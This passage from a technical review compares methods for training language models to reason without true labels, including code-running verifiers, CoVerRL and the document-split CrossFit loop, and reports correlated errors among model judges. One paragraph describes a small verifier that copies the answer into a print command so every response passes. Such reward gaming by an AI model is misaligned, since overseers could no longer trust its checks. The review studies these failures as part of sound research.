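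Running the code accounts for only part of the improvement. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with TTRL, 18.3% when the verifier judged responses without running any code, and 20.8% with the full method. Liao and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from using a second model. When each solver acted as its own verifier, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of their gains, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 16.7%. The second model can hardly have supplied the answers, since it solves only 1.7% of AIME problems.

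An interpreter calculates a program's output correctly even if the program misrepresents the question. If the verifier misreads the question in the same way as the solver, the program's output confirms the solver's wrong answer. A program can also contain no calculation. When Liao and colleagues used a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, it often copied the answer from the response into a print command, so the response passed automatically. Other programs failed to run. A small solver trained with this verifier had an average score of 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for TTRL.

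The method worked best where the translation was simple. In Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The verifier translated the puzzles into logical constraints, which a constraint-solving program checked. Accuracy on puzzles set aside for testing was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% with verification.

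### Classifiers trained on a few true answers

Many questions have no such calculation, but people may be able to answer a few hundred of them. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier on 200 questions with true answers. The model first writes reasoning and an answer for each question. Each solution is labeled "true" if its answer matches the true one and "false" otherwise. A second copy of the model then learns to predict that label from the question and the solution.

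The model then answers about 100,000 unlabelled questions. A solution enters the training data only if the classifier judges it correct and the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of uncertainty, is low. The entropy cutoff keeps roughly the most certain tenth of the solutions judged correct. The original model then trains on these solutions and the 200 labelled questions.

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned to solve word problems from the Orca-Math collection, and Llama3-8B-Instruct learned to write small programs that answer questions about images. A separate vision model ran those programs. The accuracies were:

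| Training data | Word problems | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.2% | 52.2% |
| 200 true labels | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| 200 true labels and all generated solutions | 25.6% | 52.0% |
| The same, with only the accepted solutions | 27.4% | 53.6% |
| The same, with only the most certain accepted solutions | 30.1% | 54.1% |
| 3,000 or 2,000 true labels | 30.6% | 54.5% |

Without the classifier, adding 100,000 of the model's own word-problem solutions to the training data gave worse results than training on the 200 labels alone. The two filters reduced these to 2,911 solutions, which helped nearly as much as 2,800 additional true labels. However, the entropy filter needs a large pool. With about 9,000 unlabelled image questions, it left only 338 solutions and lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%.

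Kato and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out questions with known answers, 500 for the word problems and 1,912 for the images. They used more labels than the label count suggests, because another 500 labelled word problems and 891 labelled image questions helped them decide when to stop training and how strict to make the entropy filter. They did the filtering only once, so the experiment does not test whether the classifier would remain reliable as the solver changed.

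True labels can also train two verifiers on separate data. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, Rahman and Caragea (2025) use a language model to pseudo-label texts by category. Two small classifiers each learn from a different half of the human labels and then estimate how plausible every pseudo-label is. Each classifier's estimates set the weight of the pseudo-labels in the other's training. The method achieved the lowest error on four of five data sets. However, both classifiers then train on all of the pseudo-labels, so their training data are no longer separate. They also keep updating their estimates, so both can come to rate a wrong label as plausible once they have memorised it.

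### A verifier trained on the model's own votes

CoVerRL uses no true labels in training. Pan and colleagues train one model both to answer questions and to judge its answers:

1. The model gives 32 responses to a question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model checks the reasoning in up to eight of the responses that gave this answer. The question stays in training only if more than half of the judgements are "correct".
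3. The model judges a response with the rarest answer the same number of times. In training, "correct" is the right judgement for the majority answer and "wrong" is the right judgement for the rarest one.
4. Whenever a judgement is "wrong", the model writes six revised solutions. Those that reach the majority answer earn a reward.
5. One GRPO update trains the model on its answers, judgements and revisions together.

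Pan and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training problems and used the withheld answers to measure label quality. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% with their method, while TTRL's stayed near 70%. Reward accuracy remained above 90% with their method but declined under TTRL.

The filter removed about 22% of the wrong cases at the start and nearly 50% later, while discarding about 5% of the correct ones. If 70% of the votes are right, these rates give a label accuracy of 74% at first and 82% later. To reach 88% with the later rates, about 79% of the votes would have to be right. The improvement therefore probably came from better votes as well as better filtering.

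Self-verification accuracy, the share of its own answers that the model judges correctly, also rose on MATH-500, from 55.8% to 81.2% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of this increase comes from better answers, because approving every answer is more accurate when more of them are right. Before training, the smaller model solved 53.5% of the problems, so its judgements were only about 2 points more accurate than approving everything. After training it solved 69.0%, and the gap grew to 12 points.

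The verifier remained weak on hard problems. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 9.8% of AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been right about 90% of the time. The model's own judgements were right 48.9% of the time, which means it still approved roughly half of its wrong answers.

### Where CoVerRL's gains come from

Averaged over four benchmarks, CoVerRL beat TTRL by 5.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 5.9 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 4.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. These scores let the model check its answer and revise it once. On the first attempt alone, the gains were 3.8, 3.2 and 2.7 points. Pan and colleagues also trained variants of the smallest model, with these average scores:

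| Training method | First attempt | After a possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| TTRL without questions that had a weak majority | 35.2% | 35.0% |
| CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| CoVerRL without the filter | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| CoVerRL without training the verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL without training on revisions | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| CoVerRL with TTRL's update limit | 34.4% | 34.7% |

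An untrained verifier was almost useless. Removing the filter lowered the score by only about two points, so training the model to judge solutions seems to help even when its judgements exclude no questions. A much simpler change to TTRL, discarding a question if fewer than 20% of the responses agree on an answer, achieved more than half of the first-attempt gain. Its effect on label accuracy faded during training, as the responses became more uniform and fewer questions fell below the threshold.

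The last row concerns a setting that limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. CoVerRL used a higher limit than TTRL. When both methods used the same limit, CoVerRL's advantage after a possible revision shrank from 5.7 points to 1.7. TTRL collapsed when Pan and colleagues gave it the higher limit, so the setting does not explain the gain by itself. The verifier may make larger updates safe.

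### What votes can teach a verifier

CoVerRL trains its verifier on labels from the same majority vote that the verifier is supposed to correct. Despite seeming circular, this can work if the votes are right on most questions and reasoning mistakes look similar from one question to another. In one solution that Pan and colleagues reproduce, the model turns −4z = t into z = t/4, losing a minus sign, and gives an angle of 120 degrees instead of 90. A verifier can learn to spot such slips in solutions that reach rare answers to other questions, then recognise one in a solution that reaches the majority answer. Individual wrong labels matter less because the verifier learns from many questions. Co-training depends on similar averaging, but it also assumes a second view that is independent of the first given the true label, which CoVerRL lacks.

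Two results support this explanation. The trained verifiers also became better at judging mathematical solutions from RewardBench, a separate test set, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improving from 58.6% to 70.0%. When Pan and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B-Base give its judgement without reasoning first, verification became less accurate.

Judging solutions also appears to be a partly separate skill from solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models either to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. Learning to solve problems raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy at judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while learning to judge raised it to 62.3%. The model trained to judge also solved slightly more problems on six benchmarks (21.7%) than the model trained to solve them (20.2%).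 Training a model to judge can therefore teach it something that practice at solving problems does not. But the study used true answers to label the solutions, so its results do not show that votes can adequately replace them.

CoVerRL drops a question from the training data if most of the verifier's judgements reject the majority answer. If most approve it, any judgement that rejects it counts as a mistake. The verifier therefore never earns a reward for rejecting a majority answer, even a wrong one. It can learn to reject wrong majority answers only indirectly, from the rare answers it has to reject on other questions.

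This indirect learning fails when the model makes the same mistake on a whole class of questions. Suppose it always leaves out one case in one kind of counting problem. The wrong answer wins every vote, so the verifier learns to approve the faulty reasoning. If the correct answer is the rarest among the responses, the verifier also learns to reject correct reasoning. If most of the initial votes are wrong, most of the "correct" labels teach the verifier to approve errors. Pan and colleagues report that the filter caught about 40% of cases in which a wrong answer led with more than 20% of the responses. Those cases include many weak majorities, so the figure does not show how well the filter handles errors that nearly every response shares.

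Training a verifier on votes can also fail in the opposite direction, by making it reject too many solutions. When Pan and colleagues combined majority votes with an existing training method that does not balance the two kinds of judgement, the verifier came to reject nearly every solution, including the correct ones, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. They attribute this to correct solutions resembling one another while wrong ones vary widely. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

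### Other models as peers

A different model might reject an error that the solver and its own verifier share. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), several different models answer in sequence. The procedure combines their answers, then uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely one response becomes given another, to scale the training updates. For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.2 by itself and 0.6 after a peer's response, the pointwise mutual information is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1.

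The models became more accurate on several mathematics benchmarks without training on true answers, as measured by comparing their final answers with known ones. The gap between their ability to generate answers and their ability to verify them also narrowed. But *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* leaves tests on held-out prompts to future work, so it is unclear how well the gains carry over to new questions. The method also depends on the models making different mistakes, because a peer's response can predict a shared error as well as a shared correct answer.

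### Errors that different models share

Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option:

| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average | Expected from random choice |
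|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Suppose a second model also errs on half of the questions the solver gets wrong. At the Helm rate, it would confirm 30% of the solver's wrong answers, compared with 17% if it chose among the wrong options at random. Requiring the two models to agree would remove 70% of the errors, but the remaining 30% would look independently confirmed.

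Choosing a verifier from another company reduces shared errors only slightly. On Helm, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often models share errors on open-ended questions, because every model sees the same tempting wrong options.

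Nearly all models share a few errors. *MMLU-Pro* contains more than 12,000 questions, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. No vote among those models could have labeled these questions correctly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option.

A newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, so shared errors may not fully explain why it did worse than that model.

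Shared errors also affect models that judge answers instead of voting on them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. If observed agreement is 0.7 and expected agreement is 0.4, κ is 0.5.

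Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this reflects accuracy, since better models also tend to be more similar to good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% compared with 41%.

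In a training loop, this bias would reward the solver for errors it shares with its judge. It could also cause a model-based audit, such as the one in Dr. Zero, to underestimate false agreement.

Goel and colleagues also found that differences between models are useful for training. In 12 pairs of models, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two were less similar. But they found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a strong solver and a strong verifier are likely to share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues recommend using true answers to measure the error rate of each pair of judge and model. A training loop without true labels cannot measure these rates or correct for them.

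## Training comparisons: splitting documents between solvers

CrossFit targets one source of shared errors, training on the same pseudo-labels, instead of checking labels with a verifier. Chen and colleagues apply the exclusion principle of cross-fitting to the solver that scores the proposer's questions.

### The CrossFit algorithm

CrossFit keeps Dr. Zero's proposer and solver and adds two auxiliary solvers:

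1. Each source document goes into group A or group B and stays there for the whole run.
2. One auxiliary solver trains only on questions from documents in group A, the other only on questions from group B.
3. The proposer writes a question and a pseudo-label from a document. If the document is in group A, the auxiliary solver for group B answers the question five times. If it is in group B, the solver for group A does so.
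4. The number of responses that match the pseudo-label determines the proposer's reward, as in Dr. Zero.
5. The main solver trains on the questions from both groups, exactly as before. It is the model that the whole procedure is meant to improve, and the auxiliary solvers only score questions.

Each document has to stay in the same group permanently. If a document moved from group A to group B between rounds, the solver for group A would score questions about a document whose earlier labels it had already learned. For the same reason, an auxiliary solver cannot start a new round as a copy of the main solver, which has trained on both groups. Chen and colleagues stress that the exclusion is useful only if each model's training history and the routing of questions enforce it.

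The exclusion applies only to training. An auxiliary solver can still find any document through the search engine while it answers a question, but it has no earlier labels from the excluded documents to repeat.

No solver has trained on pseudo-labels when the first round begins, so there is nothing to exclude. The CrossFit runs therefore share their first round with the ordinary Dr. Zero runs, and crossed scoring makes a difference only from the second round on.

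### One wrong label under coupled and crossed scoring

Suppose Holmes à Court's biography is in group A and the proposer's first question about his degree has the wrong label, Auckland. The main solver and the auxiliary solver for group A both train on this question. In the second round, the proposer writes another question from the biography and gives the same wrong answer.

Under coupled scoring, the main solver may repeat the error and so earn the proposer a difficulty reward. Under crossed scoring, the solver for group B answers instead, and if it reads the biography correctly every time, the proposer earns no difficulty reward. If other questions with the same number of hops earned more, the update makes the proposer less likely to generate questions like this one.

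The main solver can still learn the error from both questions. CrossFit affects the questions the proposer writes later, so its benefit builds up over several rounds.

Crossed scoring also changes the reward for correct labels. Suppose a later question is correctly labeled "Massey", and the main solver has already learned this answer from an earlier question about the same biography. It answers correctly all five times, so the question is too easy to earn a reward under coupled scoring. The solver for group B has to work the answer out and might succeed three times, which earns the proposer 0.5. This reward helps if the main solver can still learn from the question. If the main solver answers correctly every time, training on the question has no effect, and the proposer is rewarded for a useless question.

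### Accuracy after three rounds

Chen and colleagues compared four treatments: Dr. Zero, Dr. Zero with multi-sample verification (MSV), Dr. Zero with CrossFit, and Dr. Zero with both. They ran each with Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B for three rounds. In every round, the main solver trained on 1,600 questions over 25 updates, and each auxiliary solver also received 25 updates.

The test consisted of 1,325 questions from seven search benchmarks, with one attempt per question. A response counted as correct if it contained a reference answer, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles. This is more lenient than the exact match that Yue and colleagues required, so the scores are not comparable with those of the original Dr. Zero models. The average accuracies were:

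| Model and treatment | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Dr. Zero | 38.4% | 39.1% | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| 4B, MSV | 38.4% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| 4B, CrossFit | 38.4% | 39.1% | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| 4B, MSV and CrossFit | 38.4% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 49.1% |
| 9B, Dr. Zero | 40.9% | 41.7% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| 9B, MSV | 40.9% | 42.1% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| 9B, CrossFit | 40.9% | 41.7% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
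| 9B, MSV and CrossFit | 40.9% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 51.5% |

The Dr. Zero and CrossFit runs train the main solver identically until step 62 of 129, when CrossFit's solver first trains on questions from a proposer that learned from crossed scores. By the end of the second round, CrossFit was 4.3 points ahead at both sizes, and its lead roughly doubled in the third. The gain had not begun to level off, so three rounds are too few to show where it would stop.

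CrossFit scored higher than Dr. Zero on all seven benchmarks at both model sizes. The average improvement on the three single-hop benchmarks was about 7 points for the 4B model and 5 for the 9B model, and it rose to about 10 and 11 points on the four multi-hop benchmarks. Search-R1, which learns from human-annotated questions, averaged 8.7 points less than CrossFit at 4B and 7.8 less at 9B, close to ordinary Dr. Zero's averages.

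### Better labels and fewer repeated errors

The third-round audit, which used the same procedure for every treatment, gave these averages:

| Measure | 4B, Dr. Zero | 4B, CrossFit | 4B, both | 9B, Dr. Zero | 9B, CrossFit | 9B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label truth | 74.7% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 73.7% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Solver truth | 66.9% | 68.6% | 72.7% | 68.9% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| Agreement | 71.0% | 67.9% | 70.8% | 75.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
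| False-agreement mass | 6.1% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Lost credit | 2.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

("Both" means MSV and CrossFit together.) With CrossFit, false agreement fell by about half and lost credit rose above false agreement, so agreement no longer overstates how often the solver is right. With CrossFit alone, agreement is 0.7 and 0.3 points too low. The auditor left about 14% of the pairs unresolved in every treatment, so a change in coverage does not explain the fall in false agreement, but that many unresolved pairs could hide other differences.

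In the CrossFit runs, the audited responses come from the auxiliary solvers, so the table shows how reliably the loop scored its questions, not how many wrong answers the main solver learned. It also means that the rows for solver truth compare solvers with different training.

False-agreement mass depends on how many labels are wrong and how often the scoring solver repeats a wrong label. Chen and colleagues do not report the repetition rate, but dividing false-agreement mass by the share of wrong labels gives an estimate. With CrossFit, the estimated rate is about 17% for the 4B model (3.0/18.1) and 25% for the 9B model, down from 24% and 33% under Dr. Zero.

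Fewer wrong labels and less repetition both contributed to the improvement. At 4B, the share of wrong labels fell by 28% and the rate of repetition by 31%, so they mattered about equally. At 9B, the declines were 43% and 26%, so better labels account for more of the improvement. CrossFit never edits a label, so the better labels probably came from the proposer, which wrote different questions once its reward changed. Because the questions differ between treatments in the full loop, isolating the scorer's effect requires a replay with fixed questions.

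The averages also allow a rough estimate of how the proposer's incentives changed. Under CrossFit, the scoring solvers matched 79% of correct labels at both sizes, down from 87% at 4B and 90% at 9B. If every label had the average match rate for its type, Dr. Zero's formula would give these expected difficulty rewards:

| Label | 4B, Dr. Zero | 4B, CrossFit | 9B, Dr. Zero | 9B, CrossFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
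| Wrong | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Correct | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

A wrong label still earns a higher reward than a correct one, but the ratio drops from about four (4B) and five (9B) to a little over two. Most of the drop comes from higher rewards for correct labels rather than lower rewards for wrong ones. As with the earlier estimate for Dr. Zero, wrong labels may earn much less than estimated here if their match rates vary widely.

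The mix of label-response pairs changed in the same direction. Pairs with both answers correct made up about 65% at 4B with either method, and 66% to 67% at 9B. But pairs with a correct label and a wrong response rose from 9.8% to 17.0% at 4B and from 7.3% to 17.9% at 9B, while pairs with a wrong label became rarer. Correctly labeled questions that the scoring solver often misses largely replaced questions with wrong labels. Some of the replacements may look hard only because each auxiliary solver trained on part of the data.

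Easier generated questions may explain part of MSV's effect, but they are unlikely to explain CrossFit's. With CrossFit, solver truth on generated questions rose by only about 2 points, while benchmark accuracy rose by more than 8.

Adding MSV to CrossFit raised label truth in the audit by another 2.4 and 2.7 points at the two sizes, and lowered the estimated rate at which solvers repeated wrong labels to 13% and 14%. Benchmark accuracy rose by only 0.3 points at each size, which is five more correct answers out of 1,325.

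### Sampling error and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues give no margin of error for the benchmark averages, but a simple calculation provides one. For an accuracy near 50% on 1,325 questions, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,325) ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 percentage points. If two averages had independent errors of this size, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.9 points. CrossFit's gains of 8.8 and 8.4 points over Dr. Zero are more than four times as large.

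The differences due to MSV are well within this margin, at 0.7 and 0.8 points without CrossFit and 0.3 with it. Since all models answered the same questions, the true margin for a difference is probably smaller. If two models differed in correctness on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points, still larger than any MSV effect.

This calculation covers only the choice of test questions. Training is also random, because the seed (the random-number generator's starting value) affects things like the order of the data and the sampled responses. Repeating the training with other seeds would show how much the outcome varies, but Chen and colleagues do not report repeating the full loop for any treatment.

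Results from other work on search agents suggest how much scores are likely to vary between seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) reports results for three search agents built on Qwen2.5-3B, each trained with five seeds and tested on the same seven benchmarks. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.7 to 0.8 points. On Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, it was 2.2 to 2.8 points. *DAGent* (2026) reports results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with three seeds. The standard deviation was below 1.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

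If CrossFit's average varied as much as those in *SD-Search*, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and an 8-point gain would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance. A proposer-solver loop may vary more, since a small early difference changes which questions the proposer writes next. CrossFit's gains are similar at both model sizes, which serves as a partial repetition. The lack of repeated runs matters much more for MSV. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats even a 2-point gain as indefensible when it comes from a single seed.

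### Computing cost

In reserved processor-hours, the cost of each run was:

| Treatment | Processor-hours, 4B | Processor-hours, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 379 | 476 |
| CrossFit with half the auxiliary updates | 515 | 665 |
| CrossFit | 650 | 854 |
| MSV | 719 | 903 |
| MSV and CrossFit | 990 | 1,281 |

CrossFit raised the reserved budget by 72% for the 4B model and 79% for the 9B model, somewhat less than MSV did. A run took 81 hours instead of 47 at 4B, and 107 instead of 60 at 9B. The extra time is spent training the auxiliary solvers, which are not used afterward, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

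Halving the number of auxiliary updates reduces the increase to 36% and 40%. In tests on a fixed set of questions, this reduced version had nearly the same false-agreement mass as the full one. But all the benchmark accuracies for CrossFit come from runs with the full number of updates, so the reduced version may not achieve the same gains over three rounds.

The extra computation could instead be used for more rounds of Dr. Zero. At 4B, CrossFit's additional 271 hours would be enough for about two more rounds. The third round of Dr. Zero raised accuracy by 0.4 points at both sizes, so two more would add about 1 point if accuracy kept rising at that rate. The gain may be smaller, because Yue and colleagues found that further iterations of their original models brought little or no improvement. Combining CrossFit with MSV takes 2.6 to 2.7 times as much computation as Dr. Zero, and the extra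 0.3 points are too small a gain to justify the increase.

Reserved hours are a crude measure, and they exclude the external service that audited the answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet shown that CrossFit lowers the total cost of reaching a given accuracy.

### Frozen verifiers and cross-fitted critics

A model that never trains on the loop's labels cannot learn their errors. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both proposer and solver and keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as verifier. The verifier checks that each question is valid and that the documents the proposer found support the proposed answer. It also rejects questions it can answer without searching. Later, it judges whether each of the solver's responses matches the proposer's answer.

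This makes the check on the label independent of the labels used in training, but the scoring still depends on the solver in training, which produces the responses. If that solver has learned to answer "Auckland" and the label is also "Auckland", the frozen verifier correctly reports a match, and the error is rewarded unless the verifier rejected the label at the earlier stage.

The frozen copy could also answer the questions itself. It would then have no learned errors to repeat, but its success rate would become a poor guide to difficulty as the solver improved. CrossFit's auxiliary solvers avoid this problem because they keep learning from their own group of documents.

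Tan and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 38.2% to 51.5% on six benchmarks that require long searches. This result is not directly comparable with CrossFit's, which used different benchmarks, and the verifier is only one part of the method. Another part bases the proposer's reward on the number of searches in the shortest successful attempt, because a question that takes a single lookup can also have a moderate success rate. A third penalises both roles for opening many documents per search.

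Training on separate data has also helped in robotics, though it reduced prediction errors only modestly. *PAVE* (2026) applies two-fold cross-fitting to critics, models that predict how much reward will follow from a given state. Each critic labels only episodes it was not trained on. On a separate set of episodes, *PAVE* reports an average error of 0.048 for the cross-fitted critics and 0.054 for a critic that labelled its own training episodes. With five folds the error was 0.047, so two folds gave most of the benefit. The robot policy trained with two-fold critics also had a higher average success rate.

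For text classification, Rahman and Caragea found a smaller effect. When both of their classifiers learned from the same human labels instead of separate halves of them, the average error rose by 0.52%. This is unsurprising, since both classifiers later train on all of the pseudo-labels.

### Shared errors that remain

Auxiliary solvers that had never trained on a document still repeated an estimated 17% of its wrong labels at 4B parameters and 25% at 9B. If the exclusion worked as intended, training on the document can't explain these matches. Chen and colleagues list shared pretraining, overlapping web evidence, related sources and an adaptive proposer as possible reasons why solvers make the same mistakes. They note that cross-fitting changes where feedback comes from but doesn't change what makes an answer true.

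Using a different model for the auxiliary solvers would probably not remove all the errors that come from pretraining. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites an experiment in which judges from other model families also accepted answers that one language-model judge had wrongly accepted.

The proposer can make rare shared errors more common by learning, over several rounds, to favour documents and phrasings that mislead both auxiliary solvers. This can happen because a wrong label that a held-out solver repeats 17% of the time still has an expected difficulty reward of about 0.54.

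Related documents create a different problem, particularly for questions with several hops. To write a three-hop question, the proposer starts from one document and then makes two searches, which may return articles from the other group. The solver that scores the question may then have trained on wrong labels from those articles. Assigning questions by their starting document does not prevent this.

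Keeping linked articles in the same group would put nearly all of Wikipedia in one group, because most articles are linked to one another directly or through a few others. A workable rule would have to be narrower, such as keeping together all articles that the proposer used for the same question. Even then, the groups would gradually merge as the proposer wrote more questions, unless the loop discarded questions that used articles from both groups.

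## Replay experiments: which part of the split matters

CrossFit's lower false agreement in the full loop could have several causes. Changing the scorer also changes which questions the proposer writes, so by the third round the Dr. Zero and CrossFit runs differ in questions and labels as well as scorers. CrossFit also adds two solvers and trains each on only part of the data. Comparing full runs measures only the combined effect of these changes.

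### A fixed bank of 3,000 questions

To separate them, Chen and colleagues took 3,000 saved questions with their pseudo-labels and had solvers with different training histories answer them. The questions, labels, answer-matching rule and evaluation procedure stayed the same, and no proposer responded to the scores. Apart from chance, any difference in false agreement must then come from how the scoring solver was trained. The false-agreement masses were:

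| Scoring solver | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Main solver (coupled scoring) | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver, trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Random split by question | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Split by document | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Split by document, half the training | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Coupled scoring with MSV | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Split by document with MSV | 0.5% | 0.0% |

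A separate evaluator did not reduce the repetition of wrong labels when it had trained on the documents it scored. The solver trained on the same documents is separate from the main solver, as in CrossFit, but it scores the group of documents it learned from. It repeated wrong labels at least as often as the main solver did. Its slightly higher rates may reflect more memorisation, because it trained on half of the questions for the same number of updates and so saw each one about twice as often. The separate solver trained on all the data did about as badly as the main solver.

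Holding out only the question itself is not enough either. Under the random split, the scoring solver had never trained on the question it answered, but it had often trained on others from the same document. At both sizes, this split left about 85% of the false agreement that the document split removes. That is close to the 87.5% expected if each document has four questions with the same wrong answer and training on one related question is enough to teach the error.

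That estimate is rough, because chance could explain the small differences among the first four rows. With 3,000 independent label-response pairs, the difference between two rates near 6% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The random split lowered false agreement by 0.8 and 1.1 points, while the document split lowered it by 5.4 and 7.2 points, more than ten standard errors.

Extra training does not explain the result, since halving the auxiliary solvers' updates left false agreement almost unchanged.

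Better labels explain only a small part of the effect. MSV lowered false agreement under coupled scoring by 1.5 and 1.7 points, but it made no clear difference when the solver had not trained on the document. The data must therefore be split by document, whether or not a filter checks the labels first.

### Gains in correctness

The document split also made the scoring solvers more accurate. Solver truth on the bank rose from 68.7% under coupled scoring to 77.0% at 4B, and from 71.7% to 86.8% at 9B. The fall in false agreement explains only part of this gain, because wrong responses that did not match the label also fell, from 25.5% to 22.6% of responses at 4B and from 21.0% to 13.1% at 9B. Training on a document's questions therefore seems to cause other mistakes too. For example, a solver might answer a new question with something it learned from an earlier question about the same document,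 but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Chen and colleagues also report replay accuracy, averaged over five seeds. It rose from 88.1% to 91.5% at 4B and from 87.0% to 91.7% at 9B. Halving the auxiliary training gave 91.6% and 91.8%, and adding MSV to the document split gave 92.4% at both sizes. These accuracies are well above the solver truth on the same bank, and they do not explain how the two measures differ, so the differences between treatments are easier to interpret than the accuracies themselves.

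### Why more false agreement remains in the full loop

In the third round of the full loop, CrossFit still had a false-agreement mass of 3.0% at 4B and 3.7% at 9B, compared with 0.4% and 0.1% in the replay. Chen and colleagues note that the replay varies the scorer's training history but holds fixed the selection of questions, which changes in the full loop. This suggests that the remaining false agreement comes from the questions the proposer learned to ask.

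This is plausible because the reward can draw the proposer towards the few errors that both auxiliary solvers share, whereas with a fixed bank the proposer cannot shift towards them. But the shift would have to be large. Chen and colleagues do not give the share of wrong labels in the bank. If it is about a quarter, as in the third round of Dr. Zero, the held-out solvers repeated about 1.6% of the wrong labels at 4B and 0.4% at 9B. The corresponding estimates for the full CrossFit loop are 17% and 25%. Suppose solvers repeat some wrong labels a third of the time, the rate that earns the highest reward, and never repeat the rest. The labels they sometimes repeat would then have to grow from about 5% of all wrong labels to half at 4B, and from about 1% to three quarters at 9B. The proposer had only 36 updates with crossed scores to make this change.

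Another possible explanation is that both auxiliary solvers learn the recurring misreadings of the same proposer, since they train on its questions for several rounds in the full loop. The half-training control makes it less likely that the number of updates alone matters, but it does not test training on questions that change in response to the scores.

Testing the starting model on the questions from CrossFit's third round could help separate these explanations, because that model has not trained on any pseudo-labels. If it repeated the wrong labels about as often as the auxiliary solvers did, the errors would probably come from pretraining or misleading evidence, and the proposer would have selected for them. If it repeated them much less often, the auxiliary solvers would have learned them during the loop. Chen and colleagues do not describe such a test.

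### What a fixed bank cannot test

A replay cannot show how a proposer would adapt to a new scorer. A scorer that looks reliable on saved questions may have weaknesses that appear only when a proposer is trained against it. The full loop provides some evidence on this, but only for three rounds.

It also cannot isolate errors from pretraining, because every solver in the comparison starts from the same model. Models with a common origin can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two related Llama models, one of which also processes images, chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both missed.

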